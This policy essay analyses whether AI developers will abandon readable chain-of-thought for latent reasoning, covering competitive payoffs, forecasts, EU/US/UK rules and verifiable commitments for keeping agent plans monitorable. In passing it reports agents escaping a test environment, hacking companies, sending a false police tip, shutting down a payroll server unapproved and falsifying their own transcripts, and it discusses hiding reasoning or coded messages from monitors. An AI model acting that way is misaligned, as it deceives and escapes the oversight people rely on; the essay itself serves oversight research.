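Whatever the rival does, switching loses money if the gain is 4 and is more profitable than not switching if the gain is 20. With a gain of 20, both developers therefore switch and end up with 35 instead of 50, which is the standard prisoner's dilemma.

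With a gain of 8, neither developer wants to switch first, because switching alone yields 48 and staying put yields 50. But if one switches, the other does better to follow, which yields 35 instead of 29. The same pattern holds for any gain between 5 and 10.

The value of text can change too. Astra leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than its predecessor did. If that made text less useful for finding faults, so that developers lost 6 by switching instead of 10, a gain of 8 would be enough to make both switch, even though latent planning hadn't improved.

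The numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a co-author of the policy paper, asks technical researchers to find out how large the efficiency gains are, because that determines whether coordination is feasible. The example also includes only the developers. If each could keep $20 million of the savings after both had switched, they would earn $55 million each and neither would want an agreement to keep text, though the customer whose payroll server went down might still want one.

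### Does it matter whether rivals can see each other's designs?

In the middle case it matters a lot. Suppose A can't see B's architecture but thinks there is a probability $p$ that B has already switched. A should switch if

$$p > \frac{10 - g}{g}$$

With a gain of 8, the threshold is 25%. Even if both developers use written plans and want to keep using them, a 25% chance that the other will switch to latent plans would be enough to make either one switch.

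A false rumour could therefore do real damage. According to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article about the Astra controversy, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. He then gave his figure for Astra's depth. Disclosing it was sensible, but rivals could not verify it.

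With a gain of 20, seeing the other's design isn't enough by itself, because each developer wants to switch even if the other has kept text. It can still help if they compete over many releases. A developer that switches earns 60 until its rival notices and follows, and 35 after that, compared with 50 if both had kept text. Over ten releases, switching pays only if the rival takes more than six to catch up. But if both believe that only the next three releases matter, a lead of two is enough:

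$$60 + 60 + 35 = 155 > 150$$

Developers who think AI will soon automate its own development may well see the next few releases as decisive. If they do, the threat of being copied won't deter them much.

In practice, developers can see little of each other's designs. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's view that sharing architectural details, even with outside evaluators, carries a high risk of leaks. They argue that if all developers reported how monitorable their models were, each would have some assurance about the others. In the middle case, this works only if the reports show that rivals still use text, because a report that one has switched would give the others a reason to follow.

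### How have the forecasts held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company gives its AI neuralese in March 2027, feeding its hidden states back to the early layers and storing its long-term memory as vectors. Kokotajlo and colleagues believed in April 2025 that leading companies hadn't yet done this because the gain was small relative to the loss of training efficiency. They forecast that research would increase the gain and reduce the loss by April 2027. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces this reasoning.

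That leaves four months. Astra's loops partly fit the description because they send vectors back to earlier layers, but the reported design still produces a token after each set of loops. Davies and Bearman looked at evidence up to October 2026 and found no frontier model confirmed to use a latent reasoning architecture.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also allowed for other outcomes. In one, training written reasoning to look harmless could lead models to communicate subtly through it. In another, the first AIs to automate AI research could still think in mostly faithful English, which Kokotajlo and colleagues said would make their story considerably more optimistic. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to choose the likeliest course for the big questions but had to fill in many details that were each unlikely.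 If neuralese arrives late, that alone is little evidence about the rest of the scenario.

Other forecasters have put numbers on the shift. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) collects estimates on a forecasting site. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, with three relevant questions: Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese* and Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*

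| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 13 forecasters, 2025 | First public model with neuralese recurrence | June 2027 |
| Metaculus, 49 forecasters, November 2025 | The same | December 2027 |
| Manifold, November 2025 | Leading model trained to think in neuralese by the end of 2030 | 86% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | Early transformative AI primarily uses text | 47% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Leading model reasons in latent space | 39% by January 2027, 65% by January 2029 |

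The Manifold questions had only 10 to 20 traders each, and all these estimates are older than Astra. They also describe different events. The 47% comes from Fabien Roger's question, and the other 53% includes outcomes without neuralese. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Roger counts an AI as relying on text only if it stays within the limit of 100,000 operations without words and uses at least a million operations to produce an answer. An AI that answered after very little reasoning would fail the second condition even if it didn't use neuralese.

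Roger asks about the first AI able to speed up AI progress 30-fold. Astra can be at most an early hint about such a system. If GPT-4 needed about as many operations per pass as GPT-3, Astra would need at most 800, far below both Roger's limit and the stricter limit of 10,000 that *13 Arguments* prefers.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that models will still reason in text in 2027. They may, but it also predicts that language models will reach a widely acknowledged plateau, and models have kept improving in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Because the forecast expects text reasoning to survive as a result of stalled progress, it doesn't tell us much about what will happen if progress continues.

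### What did the experts tell AISI?

For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, governments, non-profits and universities. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would take over. They also disagreed about action monitoring. That disagreement matters to the payoffs because a developer that trusts action monitoring will think it loses less by giving up text.

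The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Its central finding is that the present foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. In a post introducing the report, Taylor explains that its ratings cover the period before AI fully automates AI research, and that "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest could become a central part of oversight as models need written reasoning less.

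So far, events support the finding about erosion better than they support a takeover by latent reasoning. In May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) listed hidden-state architectures as something that would severely weaken monitoring "if they emerged". Four months later, a limited version was reported in a commercial model. AISI's own tests of Astra found a large jump in what it could do without writing out its reasoning.

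### Is Astra the start of a race?

There is no public evidence yet that any two developers are responding to each other, as a race would require. Pachocki's limit on depth suggests restraint. The published research has also moved toward fewer loops.

Raschka doubts that the loops explain why Astra writes less. According to Wallstreetcn, he thinks stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. His example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in which Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This is a good explanation for shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Astra is so much better at controlling what it writes.

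However, developers' current restraint may not last, since loops are easy to add later. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it despite heavy criticism. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but that a slide towards many loops would be very bad. Korbak, now at OpenAI, had already said that a move to latent-reasoning architectures was probably the most worrying threat to monitoring.

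Rivals would have existing work to build on. Meta researchers published Coconut in 2024. Wallstreetcn lists looped designs from Google (Mixture-of-Recursions) and ByteDance (Ouro), as well as Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in 2026. Because these are research systems or small models, they are evidence that the developers could follow, but not that they have decided to.

Developers still seem to value text, judging by their statements about their leading models. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, though harder to monitor, remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Neither statement rules out loops. The clearest sign of a race would be a rival adopting loops and OpenAI then using more of them.

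### Do agents' plans face more pressure or less?

Competition gives developers much less reason to make the written list of subgoals latent than the reasoning behind it. The five-line plan is only 0.04% of the 100,000-token run, so removing it would save little compute, and it would lose the customers who want to approve the plan. Parts of the plan also have to be in words because the server owners need to read and answer them.

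Developers probably face more pressure to make the deliberation behind the plan latent in agents than in ordinary chatbots. Agents run for longer, so shorter reasoning saves more. They also learn largely by carrying out tasks step by step, where recurrence is less of a drawback than in pretraining.

Agents could also store plans in memory in a form other than text. Taylor points out that today's systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, but future ones might use vectors. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which all the agents working for one company share memory banks of this kind. The cloud-bill agent could then write a new five-line plan each month while relying on a vector it had saved the month before.

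A commenter on *13 Arguments* compares such learning to neuralese. The author replies that a model without enough depth would still have to write out any complicated reasoning, no matter how it had learned the facts, unless it came across a ready-made strategy. An agent that saves its own plans as vectors would come across such a strategy every month.

Customers have no say over the agents that developers use for their own research. Nobody outside the company approves those agents' plans, and faster agents could help the developer finish its next model sooner. In *AI 2027*, agents of this kind switch to neuralese. For these agents, pressure to keep plans in words would have to come from the developer's own need to find faults, or from rules.

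## What have developers and governments promised about readable reasoning?

So far, developers and governments have mostly published advice and reporting requirements. The fullest advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum recommends four norms in its January 2026 brief. Developers should publish tests of monitorability and report their models' results "as appropriate". They should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written text for long serial reasoning. They should also treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures.

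The norms on training and architecture both begin with "all else equal", which weakens them a lot. A developer usually considers latent reasoning because it expects a faster, cheaper or more capable model, in which case all else isn't equal. The last norm is slightly stronger. In the forum's example, a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. There is no example of a developer turning down a large gain.

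The preference about architecture is also temporary, lasting only until interpretability methods, which look inside the network, provide similar insight. In January the forum thought they didn't yet, and it left open who would decide when that changes.

Under this wording, people could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra follows the norm. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it still has to write down very long reasoning, so OpenAI could argue that it does. A critic could reply that Astra needs written reasoning much less than its predecessor did. The forum set no limit on depth, so neither side could prove its case from the brief.

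The forum doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning, because developers might then feel pressure to clean it up for readers. This worry is sensible, since OpenAI found that penalising a model for what it writes can teach it to hide misbehaviour. But without publication, the public would see monitorability scores and not the reasoning they are based on.

The advice against training on reasoning has an exception for process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps and may require training the chain of thought. The forum accepts that this could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

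### What has each developer said?

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases", meaning its structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This isn't a promise to keep reasoning in text. OpenAI notes that monitoring can also use actions or hidden states, and writes that "so far" it has also relied on chains of thought. It could therefore stop using readable reasoning and still base its safety cases on monitorability.

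In the table, "unconfirmed" means that a policy may exist. It shouldn't be taken as a refusal.

| Developer | Preserving readable reasoning | Not training on it | Reporting monitorability | Limiting architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relies on monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor | Fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning | Published detailed results for Astra | Gave an upper limit for Astra's depth |
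| Google DeepMind | Describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative | Unconfirmed | Acknowledges that Argon is less monitorable than earlier models | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Has raised concerns about its Mythos models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, and considers it risky to share architectural details |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
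| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Nearly all of these statements describe existing models. OpenAI could start grading the reasoning of Astra's successor, or double its depth, without contradicting anything it has said about Astra. A company that signs a three-year contract for an agent to manage its cloud bills has no assurance that next year's version will reason in text.

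General safety policies don't establish what a company would do with its models' reasoning either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese developer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and gave xAI and DeepSeek failing grades. These grades are weak evidence about how a company would treat reasoning because they cover safety in general.

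Open models let people read the reasoning without relying on a developer's promise. Anyone who downloads and runs one of DeepSeek's models can read its raw reasoning, and they keep that copy even if the company later changes its policy. Such a change could easily affect the next model, though.

### What must a developer tell the European Union?

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet those duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code, and xAI said it would sign only this chapter. The Commission began enforcing rules under the Act on August 2, 2026, according to its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

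A company that follows the chapter sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Among other things, the company must explain whether the model materially changes the wider risks that safety measures must address. Examples of what to include are information about how well those measures work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans", and a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability.

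Constantin is broadly right that the code turns the 2025 request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office, but the duty is loose. The chapter gives less legible reasoning only as an example of relevant information and sets no test or minimum score for it. A developer could report that its model's reasoning had become much harder to read and still release the model if it could justify the overall risk as acceptable.

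Companies have firmer duties to document a model's architecture. Every Model Report must describe the architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from those of the company's other models on the market, so the AI Office should learn about a new set of loops. The company must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years after release and provide it on request.

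The company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on monitors that read reasoning, those conditions would presumably include a loss of readability. The company would then have to update its report if reasoning became unreadable.

A developer can sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still promptly send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the information about changed risks. So it can't use the extension to delay telling the AI Office about less legible reasoning.

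The AI Office also receives samples of what the model did in tests. There must be at least five random ones from each relevant evaluation, and they can include agents' trajectories. Five is very few. If one trajectory in 20 contained a misleading plan, the chance that all five samples would miss it is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also include any trajectory that materially helps explain a risk, although this depends on someone there noticing it.

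The chapter applies to models, and to products built on them only to the extent that those products affect a model's risks. It doesn't require the cloud-bill agent to show the finance manager a plan or wait for her approval.

### The United States and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves companies to design their own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must disclose the evidence behind their practices, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

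Under this approach, a developer whose safety plan relies on readable reasoning has the most to explain about it. One that relies on watching actions could probably adopt latent planning with much less to explain.

These laws also cover the agents that developers use for their own research. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards. A developer that stopped monitoring its research agents' reasoning might therefore have to explain what safeguards it was using instead.

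Houser (2026) wrote in *The Other AIs* in late September that a bipartisan AI safety bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune had stalled in Congress.

Britain relies more on cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI stressed that it wasn't trying to impose requirements.

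On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office announced a more ambitious plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Readable reasoning could fit under several of those headings, but the compact is still a proposal.

Much will depend on how standards define monitorability. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines it to include evidence from actions, outputs and any other available source, so a latent planner could rate well if its actions were easy to check. A standard based on that definition might protect the payroll server without giving the manager a plan she could correct.

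### Why would unreadable reasoning matter in court?

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not mean losing the ability to scrutinise it. Besides Hugging Face, it cites OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini, which broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

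Reasoning matters in law because sending the false tip can be a crime if the sender knows it is false and an honest mistake otherwise. When the sender is a person, a court can look at their notes and question them. An agent's written reasoning could provide similar evidence, though the court would use it to decide which person or company was responsible.

In the payroll case, the reasoning could help a court assign blame. If it shows that the agent took "let me check" for a yes, the developer may be at fault. If it shows that the agent relied on the company's instruction not to wait more than a day, the company may be at fault.

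*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws. A court could judge such an agent by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks this comparison will work less well as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or reasoning in latent space.

The accountability argument has limits, because legal liability doesn't always depend on what somebody was thinking. An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness, and a manufacturer for a defective product, without proof of intent. Courts could treat AI agents similarly, which would help someone harmed by the payroll shutdown get compensation even if nobody could read the agent's plan.

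Written reasoning can also be unreliable evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. A court would need to know that the agent couldn't edit its own record.

### Should the law restrict architecture?

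A law could go beyond reporting and limit latent designs directly. One objection is that this would address only part of the problem, because training can also make reasoning harder to monitor. A developer could obey a ban on loops and still produce a model whose reasoning leaves out most of what matters. This is a good reason not to rely on such a ban alone, but not to ignore architecture.

Opponents can also argue that the law should regulate what agents do rather than how they reason, for example by requiring an owner's written consent before a shutdown. This argument is convincing only for harms that somebody has anticipated.

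The objection about timing is harder to answer. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. A ban written for today's transformers might cover fairly harmless designs that pass a vector from token to token, and it might outlast its purpose if researchers learn to read vectors better than text. The Frontier Model Forum dealt with this by making its preference temporary, which is easy in a voluntary brief. A temporary law would need a regulator able to judge when the condition for ending it had been met.

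A ban on latent planning in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. If latent planning turned out to be much cheaper, those developers could take customers from the ones who obeyed. To enforce the ban, regulators would also need to see the architectural details that developers most want to keep secret.

These objections make a strict ban hard to justify on present evidence. They are much weaker against a duty to report, which would help provide the missing evidence and could stay in place as designs change.

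### Readable to whom?

A developer could keep every word of its agents' reasoning readable and never show any of it to a customer. The existing rules and practices give different people very different access:

| Reader | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | All the reasoning, if the company keeps it |
| Outside evaluators | Under the EU chapter, chains of thought "as appropriate" |
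| The EU's AI Office | The full Model Report and sample trajectories |
| The customer | The written plan, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning |
| The public | Published test results and, where necessary, a shortened Model Report |

The developer has the best access, and the Hugging Face incident shows why a text record matters. Henry notes that METR couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. If the agents had planned in vectors that nobody saved, the investigators couldn't have recovered the plans by rerunning the model.

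Henry wants people to read both what models write and what they compute. But he quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long runs by agents.

Outside evaluators could check whether a developer's account of its models' reasoning is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge leading developers' claims about safety and security. The EU chapter partly addresses this by requiring adequate access for independent evaluators, which can include hidden states as well as chains of thought. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But a company can go without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

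The finance manager needs less access than an evaluator before the agent acts, because she can make her corrections from the five-line plan alone.

Once payroll has gone down, she needs to know why the agent didn't wait for the owner, but only the developer can read the text that contains the evidence. The developer may be at fault, so she has good reason to want someone independent to read it for her.

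## Which commitments would keep plans auditable, and how could they be verified?

The cloud-bill company wants its contract to include a promise that the agent's plans will stay readable, but a developer could mean almost anything by that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A commitment about plans has the same problem unless it names something an outsider can measure or look up. Six candidate commitments come close to meeting that standard, though a developer could follow the wording of any of them while defeating its purpose.

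### Limiting what agents do in vectors

A cap on opaque serial depth would limit how long an agent can plan without writing anything readable. It would set a numerical limit in line with the Frontier Model Forum's preference for designs that need written reasoning. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A cap of 34,000 would therefore probably allow every model now in use that reasons in text. Under that cap, a model with a depth of 5,000 per pass could produce at most five continuous thoughts before the pass that writes a word.

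The depth cap would deny developers any gains from longer latent planning, which so far look modest next to the savings from concise writing. It would also need raising every few years as ordinary models get deeper. A developer could meet it in letter only by training a deep latent model and then training a shallow one to imitate it. Redwood Research warns that the shallow model might pick up skills it couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, and wants companies to disclose this kind of training. The evidence of compliance would be a depth calculation for the settings customers get, because a developer can run a looped model for more loops after testing it.

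Depth is a less informative measure for groups of agents. Redwood Research suggests also tracking how much computation a system does without passing through text. If 1,000 agents exchange vectors, that amount could be 1,000 times as large as for one agent, even if the longest chain of steps hardly grows. Requiring agents to send each other only text would prevent this and give investigators a record to read, but communicating in text is slower, as the experiments with shared caches showed.

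Agents could still leave vectors for each other in a shared memory, so the rule has to cover memories and files too. Software can reject anything that isn't text. Agents could also use text as a code. To check for this, an evaluator could have another model paraphrase the messages and see whether the team's performance drops. Redwood Research describes a strict paraphraser that would replace a 20-digit number with a random one if nothing else in the context explained it. A small drop wouldn't prove much, because paraphrasing can also remove useful words such as "probably".

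### Protecting the written plan

The finance manager would gain most from a rule that the agent must write its next subgoal before any consequential action. She could then stop a shutdown before it happened. Each subgoal takes only about 15 tokens, so the main burden is on her attention. But the agent could write "Continue with the approved plan" every time, or split a deletion into small commands that don't count as consequential. She can confirm from the log that a subgoal came before the action, but only test runs with edited subgoals can show whether it affected the action.

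A promise not to train on plan text should distinguish the plan from the reasoning behind it. The five-line plan is ordinary output, which developers routinely train. They should at least avoid rewarding an agent whenever a reviewer approves its plan, because that would teach it to write plans that reviewers like. A stricter promise makes sense for the reasoning, because an agent can learn to leave out whatever a grader penalises. Under that promise, developers would lose one way of correcting bad reasoning and reducing the compute it uses.

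A developer that promises not to grade what a model's reasoning says could still penalise its length. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips under such a penalty. The model began abbreviating, and readers could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. The promise should therefore cover every reward that depends on the reasoning text, including its length. To verify it, an evaluator could check a full list of the rewards used in training and test versions of the model saved during training.

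Storing plan records is comparatively cheap. A service that handles a million runs a day, at 100,000 tokens each, produces about 400 gigabytes of text a day. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the records may contain customers' secrets. A developer could also technically comply by keeping only the final plan and discarding the drafts and reasoning. An agent might alter its own record, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

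Tampering is easier to detect if the software gives each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record and $H$ is the function that calculates the fingerprint. The developer sends the latest fingerprint to the company every day. If anyone later changes an old record, the fingerprints no longer match. Matching fingerprints can't show that the record was complete or accurate when it was written.

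### A score that can block a release

A monitorability threshold would stop a developer from releasing a model whose behaviour monitors can't reliably check. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out two things a developer would have to show: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible. The first condition gets harder to meet as models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

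According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. This is a partial precedent for a monitorability threshold, which could require stronger safeguards for models that score below it.

Such a threshold could sometimes block the safer of two models. For example, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but Astra misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests.

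A developer could also pass by averaging its test scores. If a model scores 0.9 on 12 tests and 0.2 on another, its average is about 0.85, although monitors would miss most of what the last test measures. The threshold should apply to each test separately. It should also specify the monitor and how much computation it gets, because Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor improves faster with more computation when it can read the reasoning. Otherwise a developer could pass with a monitor that uses far more computation than the one it deploys. The best evidence would come from outsiders who run tests the developer hasn't seen.

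Blocking a release doesn't limit how a developer uses the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The threshold should therefore also apply before a developer gives its own research agents access to tools.

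### What Redwood Research proposes

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish enough information for outside scientists to see how the companies trade performance against monitorability. The proposal sets no limits on design.

Companies would regularly report the depth of their models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. They would give the rough range of depths, ideally including the deepest model in real use and the models staff use most. Because depth figures can leave out communication between agents, companies would ideally also disclose whether agents exchange vectors, share parts of their caches or store memories as vectors. Companies could also, or instead, report whether a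 new method improves what a model can do without written reasoning by much more than the model's overall ability would predict.

Including prototypes is one of the proposal's best features, because a company can abandon an unreadable design more cheaply before it has built a large model around it.

Companies would also publish their evidence on how monitorable these models are and how that varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method makes a leading model much deeper.

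Finally, each company would publish a policy on architecture, explaining which designs it thinks could allow much more latent reasoning, how it would recognise them, and what test results would convince it that such a design was still monitorable. It would also explain how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would publish any changes to the policy and disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to these designs.

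A company could meet all of these commitments and still build an agent with unreadable plans, as long as it disclosed that the plans were unreadable. The disclosure would still help the cloud-bill company, which could choose another supplier.

### Checking a design without seeing it

Redwood Research thinks evaluators could verify depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. In practice, the process might look like this:

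1. The developer publishes its method for calculating depth and applies it to open models, so anyone can check the method.
2. It uses the same method on its own models and reports each result as a multiple, such as 1.8 times the depth of Gemma 3 27B.
3. The evaluator separately interviews engineers who built or run the models, and asks whether the figure is right and whether the list of models is complete.
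4. Employees can contact the evaluator in confidence if they think either is wrong.
5. The evaluator publishes its conclusion and says what it couldn't check.

If a company reports its model's calculated depth as a multiple of an open model's, rivals can't tell from a figure such as 1.8 whether it added layers or repeated existing ones. Using a multiple also makes it harder to present a model too favorably. Calculated depth is an upper bound, and a company can often lower it by finding a cleverer way to do the same computation. Redwood Research wants companies to apply any such shortcut to the open model as well.

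Interviews alone could miss a secret project. Suppose six of a company's 300 engineers know about an unreported prototype, and an evaluator interviews 15 engineers at random. The evaluator has about a 27% chance of interviewing at least one of the six. A confidential channel helps because any of the six can come forward without waiting for an interview.

The developer could also give the evaluator a fingerprint of the file that describes the design. If a regulator later obtained the file, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it.

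### A rule about architecture or a rule about outcomes?

Suppose one developer builds a looped model with a depth of 40,000 that still writes clear, informative reasoning, and another builds an ordinary model with a depth of 10,000, then penalises long reasoning until the text becomes a string of abbreviations. Suppose also that monitorability is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Looped model | Ordinary model |
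|---|---|---|
| Depth | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Lowest monitorability score | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Rule: depth of at most 34,000 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Rule: every score at least 0.8 | Allowed | Blocked |

The architecture rule gets both cases wrong if the aim is to keep reasoning useful to overseers. A rule on outcomes seems clearly better here, but that depends on the scores in the table being right. A model might hide what it can do, or the tests might leave out the kind of planning that matters.

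The architecture rule can be applied earlier, because a developer can calculate depth before training begins. Monitorability scores are available only after the developer has paid for much of the training, when it has strong reasons to find the results acceptable. Monitoring is also more likely to fail with the looped model, which depends less on written reasoning and could stop producing it after a later round of training.

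It would be better to base the amount of testing on a model's depth, and the decision to allow its use on the test scores. The looped model would take extra tests, pass them, and repeat them after any major retraining, while the ordinary model would fail the standard tests and be ruled out. Redwood Research's proposed policy allows this, because under it companies would state what evidence would clear a suspicious design.

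### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that wants to keep readable plans but fears losing customers could promise to keep them only while its rivals do. This could work even if nobody can check the rivals perfectly. In the earlier example with two developers and a gain of $8 million a month from switching alone, each would switch if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the other already had. Suppose developer A puts that chance at 30%. An evaluator who would catch a switch 80% of the time then reports finding nothing. The chance falls to

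$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

so A keeps its written plans.

When the gain was $20 million, switching paid only if a developer could stay ahead for more than 60% of the releases that mattered, so the speed of detection matters more. If a developer released a model every two months and reported every six months, it could stay ahead for three releases, and switching would pay if fewer than five releases mattered. If an on-site evaluator cut the delay to one release, switching would pay only if a single release mattered. This assumes the rival can follow as soon as it finds out. If the rival needs months to build its own latent planner, the threat is weaker and the promise probably needs a financial or legal penalty.

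The promise must also define what counts as matching. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for outside evaluators by pledging the same at OpenAI, but that the programme that followed gave them less access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. If a promise about plans were equally vague, each developer could accuse the other of breaking it first.

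Conditions make the most sense for the depth limit and the release threshold, where a rival could gain a real advantage. Keeping records and writing subgoals before shutdowns are so small a burden that developers could promise to do both unconditionally.

### Could embedded evaluators check these promises?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes, but it can require some redactions. These terms are clearly better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report and which Anthropic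 could have blocked from publication.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they relied on redacted material. Redactions would weaken a depth check less, because the public mainly needs one number and a method it can test on open models.

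METR has also been willing to question a company's thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

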